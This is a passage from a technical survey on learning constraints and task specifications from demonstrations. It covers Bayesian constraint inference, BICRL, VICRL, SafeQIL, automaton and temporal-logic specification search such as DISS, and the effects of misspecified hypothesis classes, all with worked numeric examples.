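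In the example, the search marks the bridge as forbidden (m = 0.47), then the field (m = 0.12), and stops before the hill (m = 0.002). It would give the same answer after 2,000 trips along the road. If each place is forbidden with prior probability 0.2, the posterior probability that the field is forbidden is 0.31 after five trips, so the search has probably marked it wrongly. After 2,000 trips, the posterior probability that the hill is forbidden is 0.97, but the search still leaves it unmarked.

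We can express the stopping rule as a prior. With N demonstrations, the search makes the same choices as a greedy search for the MAP set under a prior in which each state is forbidden with probability 1/(1 + e^(0.1N)). That probability falls from 0.38 for five demonstrations to about 1 in 22,000 for a hundred, and few designers would choose a prior that depends on the number of demonstrations in this way.

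### Tests on a grid and on people

Scobee and Sastry tested the search on a 9×9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. The expert could move in eight directions and had to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The search correctly found forbidden features, actions and states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an expert taking this route would hardly ever make that move even if it were allowed.

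False positives were more common with fewer demonstrations and with lower thresholds. The four routes show why the number of demonstrations matters. If the bridge is forbidden and the field is harmless, the chance that every trip misses the field is 53% for five trips and about three in a million for a hundred.

In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, which Scobee and Sastry divided into one-foot squares. Scobee and Sastry had already learned the reward from people who crossed the same space without the obstacle. The search detected the obstacle in the middle, but it also forbade three squares outside the obstacle and missed some of the obstacle's squares. The missed squares were already unlikely to be visited, given the constraints the search had chosen. A lower threshold might have added them, at the risk of wrongly forbidding more squares.

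In both tests the learner had a reward function before it looked for constraints. Without one, a low reward could explain an avoided square just as well as a ban. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that inferring rewards and constraints together can make each considerably more ambiguous.

### Two opposite errors

Maximum likelihood needs a stopping rule to keep it from forbidding too much. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that if every combination of state-action pairs is a candidate, the maximum-likelihood set always forbids everything that the demonstrations don't contain. The table compares the point estimates with the exact posterior after five trips along the road.

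| Place | Maximum likelihood | MAP, prior 0.2 | Probability forbidden, prior 0.2 | Probability forbidden, uniform prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bridge | Forbidden | Forbidden | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Field | Forbidden | Allowed | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Hill | Forbidden | Allowed | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Quarry | Tie | Allowed | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Maximum likelihood forbids the hill, although an expert free to cross it would do so less than once in 400 trips, even with the bridge and the field closed. As in the earlier example of a single tile, any chance above zero that the expert would cross it is enough for maximum likelihood to forbid it.

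A prior that favours few constraints causes the opposite error. The MAP set allows every state unless there is strong evidence that the state is forbidden. It would allow the field until the 11th trip and the hill until the 560th. With a prior of 0.01, it would allow the field until the 37th trip.

Suppose the robot has two new errands, and entering forbidden ground carries a penalty of 100 steps. With a prior of 0.2, crossing the field on the first errand would save 4 steps but carry an expected penalty of 31. The MAP robot crosses it. On the second errand, crossing the hill would save 30 steps and carry an expected penalty of 20. The maximum-likelihood robot avoids the hill. A robot that averages over the posterior avoids the field and crosses the hill.

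The quarry produces an exact tie under maximum likelihood, as the grey tiles did, and also under MAP with a uniform prior. A map with 50 such places has about 10^15 equally good sets of forbidden states, and the program's choice among them depends on something arbitrary, such as the order of its candidates. Ties also occur between two states that lie on exactly the same routes. If the bridge and a ramp are always used together, forbidding the bridge, the ramp or both removes the same trips. The greedy search forbids only one of them. If it picks the bridge, a later robot that joins the ramp from the side gets no warning.

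### Sampling sets of forbidden states

Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (BICRL) was the first method to replace the single set of forbidden states with a posterior. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) presents it as an answer to earlier work that learned only point estimates. A hypothesis in BICRL is a list of zeros and ones, one for each state, and a penalty for violations. The likelihood is a product of the probabilities of single actions, so the learner can use incomplete trajectories and even isolated steps.

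BICRL samples constraint sets with MCMC, a random walk that can move by flipping one state at a time between forbidden and allowed. Suppose the current set forbids only the bridge, and the program proposes forbidding the field too. This makes the five demonstrations 1.88 times as probable, but the prior of 0.2 makes the larger set a quarter as probable a priori. The program therefore accepts the flip with probability 1.88 × 0.25 = 0.47. In the long run, the field is forbidden in 31% of the samples, which matches the exact answer in the table.

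*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* lists two summaries that BICRL can report: the most probable (MAP) set of forbidden states and the posterior mean. Each state's entry is one if the state is forbidden and zero if it is not, so the mean of an entry is the marginal probability that the state is forbidden. Answering questions about a whole route still requires the posterior samples themselves.

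A walk that flips one state at a time can get stuck. If either the bridge or the ramp must be forbidden and the prior for each is 0.01, the set with both is 99 times less probable than either one alone. To switch explanations, the walk has to pass through the set with both or the set with neither, which may be even less probable given the demonstrations. A short run might visit only one explanation and give a marginal probability near 1 for the bridge and near 0 for the ramp, when both should be about 0.5.

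Large maps are also a problem because each flip changes what the expert would do, so the program has to plan again to find the new likelihood. Papadimitriou and colleagues propose a hierarchical version that infers constraints within parts of the map and then combines them. They report that BICRL infers constraints more accurately than earlier methods and leads to safer policies. It works mainly with discrete states, and the survey describes extending it to continuous states as an open problem.

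### Learning from recordings of violations

A later method avoids planning by using ranked recordings, as Bayesian REX does for rewards. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) ask a person to sort recordings into groups from best to worst. Each recording counts as preferred to every recording in a worse group. The learner gives each feature a penalty weight and an indicator for whether it is a constraint. At each step, the sampler picks a feature and either flips its indicator or changes its weight by a small random amount.

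In one test, a simulated vehicle had to reach a goal while avoiding two regions with penalties of −10 and −100. From 60 recordings in each of three groups (good, bad and very bad), the sampler found which two of four features were constraints. A version without the indicators wrongly gave weight to the other two. The sampler did not at first learn how much worse the second region was, because a ranking doesn't measure the size of the differences. Its estimate improved significantly after the person added that the gap between the bad and very bad groups was about four times the gap between the good and bad ones.

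The second test used two simulated walking robots that should not cross a boundary. The comparison method, Inverse Constraint Learning (ICL), alternates between improving a policy and updating a single constraint.

| Robot | Boundary | Squared error, ICL | Squared error, sampler | Time, ICL | Time, sampler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 8 | 69.74 | 0.073 | 20,650 s | 3,298 s |
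| Ant | 10 | 103.37 | 0.20 | 22,703 s | 3,165 s |

The square roots of ICL's errors are 8.4 and 10.2, so it placed the boundary roughly at the robot's starting point, where the expert's demonstrations begin. This is an extreme case of forbidding too much, a tendency that Papadimitriou and Brown also observe.

These large differences don't show that a posterior is better than a point estimate. The sampler received 100 good recordings and 100 that violated the constraint, while ICL received 200 good ones, only some of which crossed the boundary. Papadimitriou and Brown also report the MAP indicators and weights, not the marginal probabilities. Their acceptance rule omits the prior, which is equivalent to using a uniform one, so their MAP estimate is a maximum-likelihood estimate found by sampling.

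### Functions in place of lists

A robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states, so they can't be marked as forbidden one by one. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), or ICRL, starts from Scobee and Sastry's likelihood but trains a neural network that estimates how likely each state-action pair is to be safe, as a number φ between 0 and 1. This is still a point estimate, since the network gives only one number for each pair.

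Variational Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning (VICRL), which Liu and colleagues published in 2023, instead gives each pair a Beta distribution over φ. As *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes it, the training objective is an evidence lower bound (ELBO), but the program sums the penalty for distance from the prior only over pairs in the data. No term explicitly pulls the distribution back to the prior for unvisited pairs, so its spread there depends on how the network generalises.

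A 2024 method by Subramanian and colleagues lets the user choose how cautious to be. It replaces the distribution for a trajectory with a low quantile. For example, if φ has a Beta(8, 2) distribution, its mean is 0.80, but a user who wants 90% confidence gets 0.63, the value that φ exceeds with probability 0.9. After many more demonstrations, the distribution might be Beta(80, 20), which has the same mean but a 90% confidence value of 0.75. The inferred constraint is meant to be at least as strict as the true one, with the chosen confidence. The user can also use the confidence level to decide when to stop collecting demonstrations.

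### SafeQIL

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) introduces Safe Q Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning (SafeQIL), which lowers the value of actions in states unlike those in the demonstrations, without inferring any constraints.

The robot practises in a simulator, and a neural network called a discriminator learns to distinguish the states the robot visits from those in the expert's demonstrations. For each state, the discriminator outputs a probability φ that the state belongs with the demonstrations. Training uses mostly the ordinary task reward where φ is high and mostly a penalty of log φ where φ is low. The penalty is −0.1 for φ = 0.9 and −4.6 for φ = 0.01.

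SafeQIL also caps Q-values outside the demonstrations. It finds the most similar demonstrated state and estimates the value of the expert's action there. If that value is 8 and the robot's Q-value for its own action is 12, training pushes the 12 down towards 8. A Q-value of 6 would not change. An untested shortcut should therefore not look much better than the expert's behaviour nearby, but an action that leads back to familiar states can still have a fairly high value.

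Papadopoulos and Vouros compared SafeQIL with ICRL and VICRL on four simulated tasks, using 40 human demonstrations for each. The table gives the average safety cost per episode, which measures violations, with the task reward in brackets. They ran ICRL with two sets of parameters, and the table shows the results from the set with the lower safety cost.

| Task | ICRL | VICRL | SafeQIL | No constraints | Human |
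| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a goal | 42.8 (−0.5) | 63.0 (21.9) | 34.2 (5.3) | 49.2 (27.5) | 0 (11.4) |
| Drive in a circle | 34.1 (8.2) | 5.5 (26.3) | 29.3 (27.1) | 392.2 (58.8) | 0 (24.3) |
| Press a button | 145.9 (−15.8) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 70.1 (−3.8) | 299.3 (19.5) | 0 (14.1) |
| Push a box | 178.8 (1.2) | 55.8 (−9.1) | 57.2 (−0.6) | 245.4 (1.5) | 0 (7.5) |

VICRL, which keeps an approximate posterior, had a lower cost than ICRL on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, it did worse than a robot with no constraints. These results are hard to attribute to the posterior because the methods differ in other ways and each figure is an average of only three training runs. On the box-pushing task, VICRL's standard deviation of 71.5 was larger than its average cost.

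SafeQIL had a lower cost than VICRL only when the robot had to reach a goal. On the button and box tasks, VICRL had low costs but strongly negative rewards, and SafeQIL gave up less reward. No method came close to the human demonstrators, who had no violations. On the box task, a plain imitation method does better than SafeQIL by the criterion that Papadopoulos and Vouros use to weigh cost against reward.

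There is little evidence so far that SafeQIL is safer because of its cap on Q-values. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed the cap on the first task, the average cost fell from 34.2 to 29.0. The standard deviation rose from 2.7 to 14.0, which they take as a sign that the cap makes training more consistent, but three runs are too few to establish that.

The discriminator also doesn't distinguish places the expert avoided from places the expert had no reason to visit. If the robot drives over the harmless hill during practice and the expert never did, φ falls there just as it would for a dangerous bridge. The penalty then discourages both, much as maximum likelihood forbids both. Each Q-value combines the task reward with the penalty, so a low value may mean that the route is slow, that it is dangerous, or only that no expert took it. An operator therefore can't use the Q-value to answer a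 safety query.

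## Inferring task rules written as automata or formulas

A set of forbidden tiles cannot express the rule that a wet robot must dry off before it recharges. The robot may enter blue (water), brown (drying) and yellow (recharging) tiles, and the rule restricts only the order in which it visits them. To learn such a rule, the learner needs task specifications as its hypotheses.

### One rule in two notations

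A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, an alphabet of symbols, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for each state and symbol. Here the symbols are tile colours, and the states are the automaton's memory, not places on the grid. The automaton reads the colours of a trip one at a time, and it accepts the trip if it is in an accepting state at the end.

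An automaton with four states is enough to represent the rule "reach yellow, never touch red, and after blue visit brown before yellow" if we ignore everything after the first recharge.

| State | Yellow | Red | Blue | Brown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry (start) | Done | Failed | Wet | Dry |
| Wet | Failed | Failed | Wet | Dry |
| Done (accepting) | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

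A trip over blue, brown and yellow tiles takes the automaton from dry to wet, back to dry and then to done. If the robot skips the brown tile, the automaton goes from wet to failed and stays there.

Temporal logic expresses the same kind of rule as a formula. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write the drying requirement as

H((yellow ∧ P blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown)).

H means "at every step so far", P means "at some step so far", and "a S b" means that a has held since b last held. The other symbols are ∧ ("and"), ⇒ ("implies") and ¬ ("not"). In words, whenever the robot is on yellow and has ever been on blue, it has not been on blue since its last visit to brown. The rest of the task is H ¬red and P yellow, and the whole rule is the three formulas joined with "and". The formula also covers what happens after the first recharge, so an automaton that matched it exactly would need a fifth state,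 for a robot that has recharged and got wet again.

### Why the search is hard

There are infinitely many automata, because nothing limits the number of states. Even with four states and four colours, each of the 16 entries in the transition table could be any of the four states, and any set of states could be the accepting ones. That makes 4^16 × 2^4, or about 69 billion, automata. With five states there are about 3 × 10^15.

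A designer could shrink the problem by fixing the memory in advance, for example with one bit for "wet", but choosing that bit requires already knowing something about the rule. The learner could instead store the robot's whole history, but there are about a billion possible colour sequences of length 15.

A program that learns rewards can often follow a gradient, as Choi and Kim's does. But each arrow in an automaton leads to one state or another, with nothing in between, and changing a single arrow can change the task substantially. If yellow leads from wet to done instead of failed, the drying requirement disappears. If brown leaves a wet robot wet, a robot that has touched water can never complete the task. Two transition tables that differ in one entry can therefore classify infinitely many trips differently.

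Different tables can also describe the same rule. Splitting "wet" into two states that behave alike gives a larger table with the same answers. *Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2022) explains that infinitely many DFAs recognise each such rule, but only one is minimal, apart from the names of its states. A learner that gives every table its own prior probability, without merging duplicates, will favour rules that have many tables.

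A search for the most probable rule in such a class doesn't need P(D), which cancels when two candidates are compared. Computing the posterior does require P(D), which is a sum over every candidate, including those the search never reached. A search may therefore find the most probable automaton within a few tries, but it can't establish that this automaton is the most probable or how much probability the others have.

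### Searching 930 formulas

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoided the infinite class of rules by writing a small grammar. Their robot already had rules to recharge and avoid lava. A person gave five demonstrations to convey one more rule, the drying requirement, for which the grammar produced 930 candidates.

Their likelihood uses two numbers for each candidate φ. The expert satisfies φ with probability p, and a robot that acts at random satisfies it with probability q. The model shares out p among the successful trips in proportion to how often random actions would produce each one, and shares out 1 − p among the failures in the same way:

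P(ξ | φ) = P_random(ξ) × p/q if trip ξ satisfies φ,

P(ξ | φ) = P_random(ξ) × (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it does not.

The program estimates p as the share of demonstrations that satisfy φ. If all five satisfy it, the demonstrations are 32 times as probable under a rule with q = 0.5 as under random behaviour, and 100,000 times as probable under a rule with q = 0.1.

The model therefore favours strict rules. The prior doesn't counter this, because it gives equal weight to every rule that the expert satisfies at least as often as a random robot does. In an unrestricted class, the most probable rule would accept only the five demonstrated trips, but the grammar used here can't express such a narrow rule. Maximum likelihood has the same tendency towards strictness with constraint sets.

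The preference for strictness also speeds up the search. If one rule implies another and both accept the same demonstrations, the stricter rule has the lower q and so the better score. The program therefore starts from the strictest rules and works towards looser ones. It calculates q only when a rule accepts more demonstrations than each of the immediately stricter rules. It calculated q for 172 of the 930 candidates, took about 95 seconds, and found exactly the drying requirement.

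Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues leave efficient marginalisation over the whole class to future work. In this example, it would have been practical even without an efficient method. Each calculation of q took 0.4 seconds on average, so all 930 would have taken about six minutes, and the normalising sum would have had only 930 terms.

The program skips a rule whenever a stricter one beats it, even narrowly, so the skipped rules could matter to that sum. For example, if a looser rule has q = 0.12 and a stricter one has q = 0.10, the looser rule is still 40% as probable as the stricter one after five successful demonstrations.

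### Allowing for slips

Like the trajectory model, this likelihood suits worlds with little randomness. Where slips are common, it counts a failed trip against a rule even if the expert chose the right actions and failed only because of a slip.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, model the expert one step at a time instead. A finished trip has value β if it satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not. Working backwards from the end, the program calculates

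Q(history, a) = the average of V over the possible results of action a,

V(history) = log Σ exp(Q(history, a)),

and the expert chooses action a with probability exp(Q − V). Each choice depends only on what has already happened, so the model can't assume that the expert foresees a slip. The program adjusts β until the modelled expert satisfies the rule as often as the demonstrations do.

In one test, the wind pushed the robot off course and the only demonstration failed. Under the new model, the true rule was still more than three times as likely as the alternatives. The older model ranked the true rule last, below the hypothesis that the robot had no task.

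Calculating these values for every possible history would take time that grows exponentially with the length of the trip. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia store the histories in a binary decision diagram, which merges branches that lead to the same results. They prove that the diagram's size grows at most linearly with the length of the trip.

The main experiment uses six demonstrations on an 8×8 grid, where the robot has ten steps to finish and slips left with a probability of 1/32 on each move. One of the six fails because the robot keeps slipping and can't dry off in time. The table gives each rule's log-likelihood relative to having no task.

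| Rule | Relative log likelihood |
| --- | --- |
| No task | 0 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three requirements | 27 |

With equal priors, the table gives a posterior in which the full rule has more than 99.999% of the probability and the runner-up, which leaves out lava, has about six in a million. But the researchers chose these eight rules by hand, so we can infer little from this about how the full rule compares with the billions of others.

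Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave open how to choose the specifications to evaluate and how to assign them prior probabilities. They consider these priors essential for avoiding overfitting and for learning from only one or two demonstrations.

### A posterior over formula templates

Bayesian specification inference deals with both questions by restricting the form of the rule. In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, every formula combines three kinds of requirement: conditions that must hold throughout (such as keeping away from a threat), subtasks that must happen eventually, and subtasks that must come before others. The designer supplies the possible conditions and subtasks, and the learner infers which requirements apply.

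The prior includes each condition and each subtask with probability 0.8. The paper uses three alternative priors for the order of the subtasks. One puts them all in a single chain, another allows several separate chains, and the third allows branching trees. A random walk (MCMC) then draws 10,000 samples, which approximate the posterior over formulas.

The likelihood can be computed without a planner. A formula with N requirements has 2^N combinations of satisfied and unsatisfied requirements, and the model treats them all as equally likely when there is no rule. Each additional requirement that a demonstration satisfies therefore doubles the demonstration's likelihood. A demonstration that breaks the formula gets a very low likelihood.

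The choice of likelihood strongly affected the spread of the posterior. With the doubling rule, the posterior contained fewer distinct formulas as demonstrations accumulated. With an alternative likelihood that gave every formula the same credit for a demonstration that satisfied it, the posterior did not narrow in this way and favoured simple formulas that explained little. So a narrow posterior may reflect the designer's assumptions as much as the evidence.

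In one test, six people gave 71 demonstrations of setting a real dinner table. With the prior that allows separate chains, the true formula was always among the five most probable. But when the learner used all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula wrongly required putting down the fork before the spoon, an order that all but four demonstrations followed. Formulas score higher for every regularity they include, so the model can easily treat a shared habit as a rule.

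The same thing happened with simulated air combat. A commander marked 24 missions as successes or failures on three objectives, and the learner inferred a formula for each. Its predictions on held-out missions had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88, compared with 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48 for the neural networks. One objective was to lose no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft. Its most probable formula also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons, which was not part of the objective but often happened on successful missions. People could spot this mistake because the formula is readable.

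Sampling took 10 minutes for 5 demonstrations in the simpler navigation tests and 90 minutes for 50. The templates keep sampling manageable, but any rule that doesn't fit them has probability zero, however long the sampler runs. The drying requirement is one such rule, because it begins only when the robot steps into water partway through a trip.

### Guessing which trips would have failed

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) presents DISS, a method that searches all DFAs over a given set of colours. DISS uses good existing programs that find small automata consistent with a list of labelled trips. Demonstrations don't come with a list of failures, so DISS provisionally labels other trips as successes or failures and revises those labels as it goes.

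In the paper's example, a robot tries to move left, but the wind pushes it into water. It goes out of its way to visit a brown tile and then heads for a yellow one. DISS would process this recording as follows:

1. Propose an automaton that agrees with all the labels so far. At first there are no labels, so it might propose "reach yellow, never touch red".
2. Use a planner to work out how an expert with this aim would behave, and calculate the surprise of the demonstrations, −log P(D | h). An action with probability 0.05 adds 3.0 to the surprise, and an action with probability 0.8 adds 0.2.
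3. Look for the point where a different label would reduce the surprise most. Here, the robot could have gone straight from the water to the yellow tile. The proposed rule counts that as a success, which makes the detour to brown surprising.
4. Choose a path that takes this short cut and label it a failure.
5. Propose a new automaton that agrees with the new label. Keep it or go back, depending on its score, then repeat.

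DISS can also make the opposite change. If the expert's choice looks too risky because many of the trips that could follow it would fail, the program relabels one of those trips as a success.

The choice of path in steps 3 and 4 replaces the missing slope. For each point on a demonstration, the planner calculates how attractive it would be to leave the demonstrated path there. The surprise depends on the automaton only through these values and changes smoothly with them, so the program can calculate which values to raise or lower, although it can't calculate a slope for the automaton itself. Accepting one more path that leaves at a given point raises the value there, and rejecting one lowers it.

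To propose automata, the program lists the 20 smallest that agree with the labels and picks one at random, favouring smaller ones. It scores each automaton by its energy:

U = size + θ × surprise.

Size is the number of bits needed to write the automaton down, and θ is a weight, which both experiments set to 1. Treating the posterior as proportional to e^−U amounts to a prior that favours simple rules. The search uses simulated annealing, which always accepts an automaton with lower energy and accepts one whose energy is higher by ΔU with probability exp(−ΔU/T), where the temperature T falls from about 100 to 1. Every ten rounds, the search returns to one of the best sets of labels it has found.

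### Two experiments on one map

Both experiments use the same 8×8 grid, with lava, water, drying and recharging tiles. In the easier one, the learner starts with the requirements that the robot recharge and avoid lava. It receives one unfinished demonstration, in which the robot slips into the water and dries off. In the harder one, the learner starts with neither requirement and receives two complete demonstrations, including one in which the robot goes directly to its goal.

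One baseline lists automata from smallest to largest, and the other is DISS with the point of departure chosen at random. DISS found automata with lower energy than either baseline for the same number of proposals. In the easier experiment, it needed fewer than six rounds to find a probable automaton. In the harder one, energy dropped sharply after about 15 rounds, when DISS found an automaton in which lava leads to a state with no way out. The best automaton in both experiments included the drying requirement.

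| Method | Easier experiment | Harder experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DISS | 353 s | 542 s |
| DISS with random departure points | 464 s | 764 s |
| Smallest automata first | 820 s | 617 s |

DISS often proposes the same automaton more than once, while enumerating automata from smallest to largest never repeats one. The planner takes most of the time and runs only once for each new automaton, so DISS is faster per proposal. The paper therefore compares the methods by number of proposals, which favours DISS less than comparing them by time would.

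The program helped all the methods by removing white tiles from the labelled paths and treating a run of one colour as a single visit, which favoured rules that do not involve counting. The researchers found this necessary for the version with random departure points. Both experiments used the same map and true rule, so they do not show how well the search would work with other maps or rules.

The best automata disagreed with the true rule about some trips that continue past a particular tile. On this map, with 15 steps to plan for, a robot that reaches that tile has practically no chance of then doing anything that would reveal the difference. Many of the automata had exactly the same energy, so choosing one as "the" MAP automaton was arbitrary.

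### A simplicity prior and unseen lava

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* acknowledges a more serious form of the same problem. If the task forbids lava but the map contains none, the learner can't discover that part of the rule. Only the prior distinguishes a rule that forbids lava from one that ignores it, as with any terrain missing from the demonstrations.

A prior that favours small automata favours ignoring lava over forbidding it. The dissertation's formula for the size of a DFA depends mainly on the number of arrows between different states. It gives 51 bits for the four-state automaton in the first table. If red has no effect, the automaton loses two of these arrows and its size falls to 39 bits. Under a prior proportional to e^−size, the automaton that ignores lava is e^12, or about 160,000, times as probable as the one that forbids it.

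Keeping the full posterior would not protect the robot here, because averaging over these two rules would give a probability of more than 99.999% that crossing lava is acceptable. There is no evidence either way. A designer who wants caution about new colours has to put it in the prior, for example by requiring every candidate rule to avoid lava, as in the easier experiment.

The scale of the prior also matters for colours that do appear. The rule "reach yellow, never touch red" needs three states and 27 bits, and the drying requirement adds 24 bits. In the experiment with six demonstrations, adding this requirement raised the log likelihood by 23, from 4 to 27. With a prior that shrinks by a factor of e for each extra bit, the simpler rule is therefore slightly more probable. But description lengths usually go with a prior that halves for each extra bit. The 24 bits then lower the log prior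 by only 16.6, and the rule with the drying requirement is several hundred times more probable.

### From a list of automata to a posterior

Because demonstrations are ambiguous, the dissertation's stated aim is to find "a distribution of specifications that plausibly explain the agent's behavior". But Vazquez-Chanlatte formally defines the problem as finding the single specification with the highest posterior probability. Similarly, the DISS paper claims to provide a belief over tasks, but its algorithm returns the set of automata it has visited.

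The number of visits to each automaton is not proportional to its posterior probability. At the start of the search, the temperature is about 100, so the program accepts an automaton whose energy is 10 higher with probability 0.91. A standard sampler with symmetric proposals that visited automata in proportion to e^−U would accept it with probability e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000. The program also returns to good sets of labels every ten rounds, which distorts the counts further.

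This is easy to correct for the automata on the list. We merge those that describe the same rule, give each remaining automaton a weight of e^−U, and divide each weight by the total. Energies of 40, 41 and 43 give probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The ratios between these probabilities are correct if the prior and likelihood are correct.

The total may still be wrong, because it leaves out every automaton the search missed. Suppose the search missed ten automata, each with an energy of 42. Each is less probable than the first two on the list, but together they hold almost half of the posterior, and the probability of the best automaton falls from 0.71 to 0.36. A prior that decreases with automaton size is not enough to make these omissions negligible, because the number of possible automata grows quickly with size.

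If we knew what share of the full posterior the missing automata hold, we could bound their effect on a safety query. In practice this share is unknown, but suppose it is 30%, and that automata that accept a route hold 95% of the weight on the list. The true posterior probability that the route is acceptable could then be anywhere from 0.67, if the missing automata all reject it, to 0.97, if they all accept it.

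DISS considers only the 20 smallest automata that agree with its labels, and extra prohibitions usually need extra arrows. The list may therefore also leave out more of the strict rules than of the permissive ones, which could make routes look safer than they are.

Repeating the search from different random starts would partly check whether the list is complete. If the answer to a safety query changes from run to run, the list is incomplete. A stable answer is less informative, because all the runs could miss the same automata. For a small class, such as the 930 formulas, summing over every formula is slower than searching but gives an exact answer. With templates, a sampler can approximate the posterior without listing every formula, though it can still miss one of several peaks.

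### Asking about the trips on which rules disagree

A learner with a list of plausible rules can look for a trip that some accept and others reject, then ask a person about it. If two automata with n and k states differ on any trip, they differ on one of at most n + k − 2 colours, so the question can be short. For example, the trip "blue, then yellow" distinguishes the rule with the drying requirement from the rule without it.

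The three recharging rules from earlier had probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The first rule accepts "blue, then yellow", and the other two reject it. If the person says this trip is acceptable, only the first rule remains. If not, the other two remain, with probabilities of 0.58 and 0.42. Asking about "blue, brown, then yellow" instead would split the probability 0.75 to 0.25.

*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* chooses questions in a similar way. The robot performs the version of the task whose acceptability is most uncertain under its posterior, and a teacher judges the result. The first question is better by that standard, because 0.40 is closer to 0.5 than 0.75 is. But if the robot already plans to dry off after crossing water, only the second question could change its plan, because there is a 25% chance that the trip is unacceptable.

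The learner can also ask about things that aren't on the map. A person can say whether a trip over lava would be acceptable even when the map has no lava, and the robot doesn't have to drive over any. But the learner won't ask about lava if it considers only small automata that ignore red. Those automata all treat lava the same way, so no question about it will ever look useful.

An expert can also choose demonstrations that make the rule easier to infer. The dissertation describes a program that uses DISS as the learner to pick such demonstrations. In an online study, people who saw these demonstrations were better at judging which behaviours fit the rule than people who saw simulated expert behaviour.

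A person would soon tire of answering hundreds of questions about whether particular trips are acceptable, so L*LM (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and others, 2024) has a large language model answer them. It gives the model a description of the task in words, which can mention lava even if the map has none. L*LM combines the answers with the DISS approach to demonstrations, and the researchers report that it learns from fewer demonstrations as a result.

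A language model's answer can be wrong, however, and a learner that treats it as certain may discard the true rule. A learner that keeps a posterior can treat the answer as evidence instead. Suppose the model labels "blue, then yellow" unacceptable, and such labels are right 90% of the time. The probability of the rule that accepts this trip then falls from 0.40 to 0.07 instead of to zero, so later demonstrations can still raise it.

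## When no hypothesis in the class is right

A hypothesis that the designer left out has a prior probability of zero, and Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the expert does. The learner is misspecified if none of its hypotheses is correct or if its model of the expert is wrong. When no hypothesis is correct, the posterior still adds up to one, so false hypotheses get all the probability.

### Two wrong explanations for a detour

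Suppose a person guides a robot arm as it carries a cup of coffee to a table. The short route takes 4 steps and passes over a laptop, and a detour takes 6. The person doesn't care about the laptop but dislikes hot coffee passing close to their body, and would accept 4 extra steps to avoid that.

The learner considers two hypotheses with equal prior probability. Under "length only", each step lowers the reward by 1 and nothing else matters. Under "laptop", passing over the laptop lowers the reward by another 4. The person follows the trajectory model with β = 1, as the learner assumes. On 15 of the 20 trips, the laptop is next to the person, so the short route passes both. On the other 5, the person stands elsewhere.

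| Position of the laptop | Trips | Detours taken | Expected under "length only" | Expected under "laptop" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next to the person | 15 | 13 | 1.8 | 13.2 |
| Away from the person | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

Each detour multiplies the odds in favour of "laptop" by e², or about 7.4, and each short trip divides them by the same number. After 14 detours and 6 short trips, the odds are e^16, or about 9 million to one.

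Now someone puts the laptop away, and the short route passes close to the person. Under both hypotheses, the short route has a reward of −4 and the detour has a reward of −6. The robot therefore carries the coffee past the person whether it uses the MAP reward, the mean reward or CVaR. Using the full posterior after the first trip, when the odds were only 7 to 1, would have been no safer, because none of its hypotheses penalises carrying coffee close to a person. The full posterior can help only where the false hypotheses disagree, such as on whether to pass over the laptop, and only until one of them has nearly all the probability.

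With more data, a posterior usually concentrates on the hypothesis whose predictions are closest to the expert's behaviour, as measured by the KL divergence. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines this closest hypothesis for models of an environment, and measures misspecification by its distance from the truth. In the coffee example, the posterior favours "laptop" because the laptop was next to the person on three quarters of the trips. With the proportions reversed, it would favour "length only" just as strongly. With an even split, neither hypothesis is closer, but chance would still rarely leave the posterior near even odds. After 100 trips, there is about a 60% chance that the odds exceed 1,000 to 1 in favour of one or the other.

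This overconfidence is a property of the exact posterior, whereas AVRIL's came from a poor approximation. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) analyses a learner that wrongly assumes all its data come from an optimal expert. In some cases the posterior still converges on the truth, but more slowly. In others, once the share of bad data passes a threshold, the learner ends up "confidently wrong" and its losses grow in proportion to time.

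### Wrong features, wrong rationality, wrong beliefs

In the coffee example, the hypothesis class is missing a feature. A missing rule, such as the drying requirement under the formula templates, has the same effect.

The class can also contain the right hypothesis while the model of the expert's rationality is wrong. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners that know how a simulated person is irrational with learners that always assume a softmax with β = 10. The wrong assumption hurt reward inference much more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a reward at the bottom of a grid because the reward at the top is farther away than that. A learner that assumes a softmax concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

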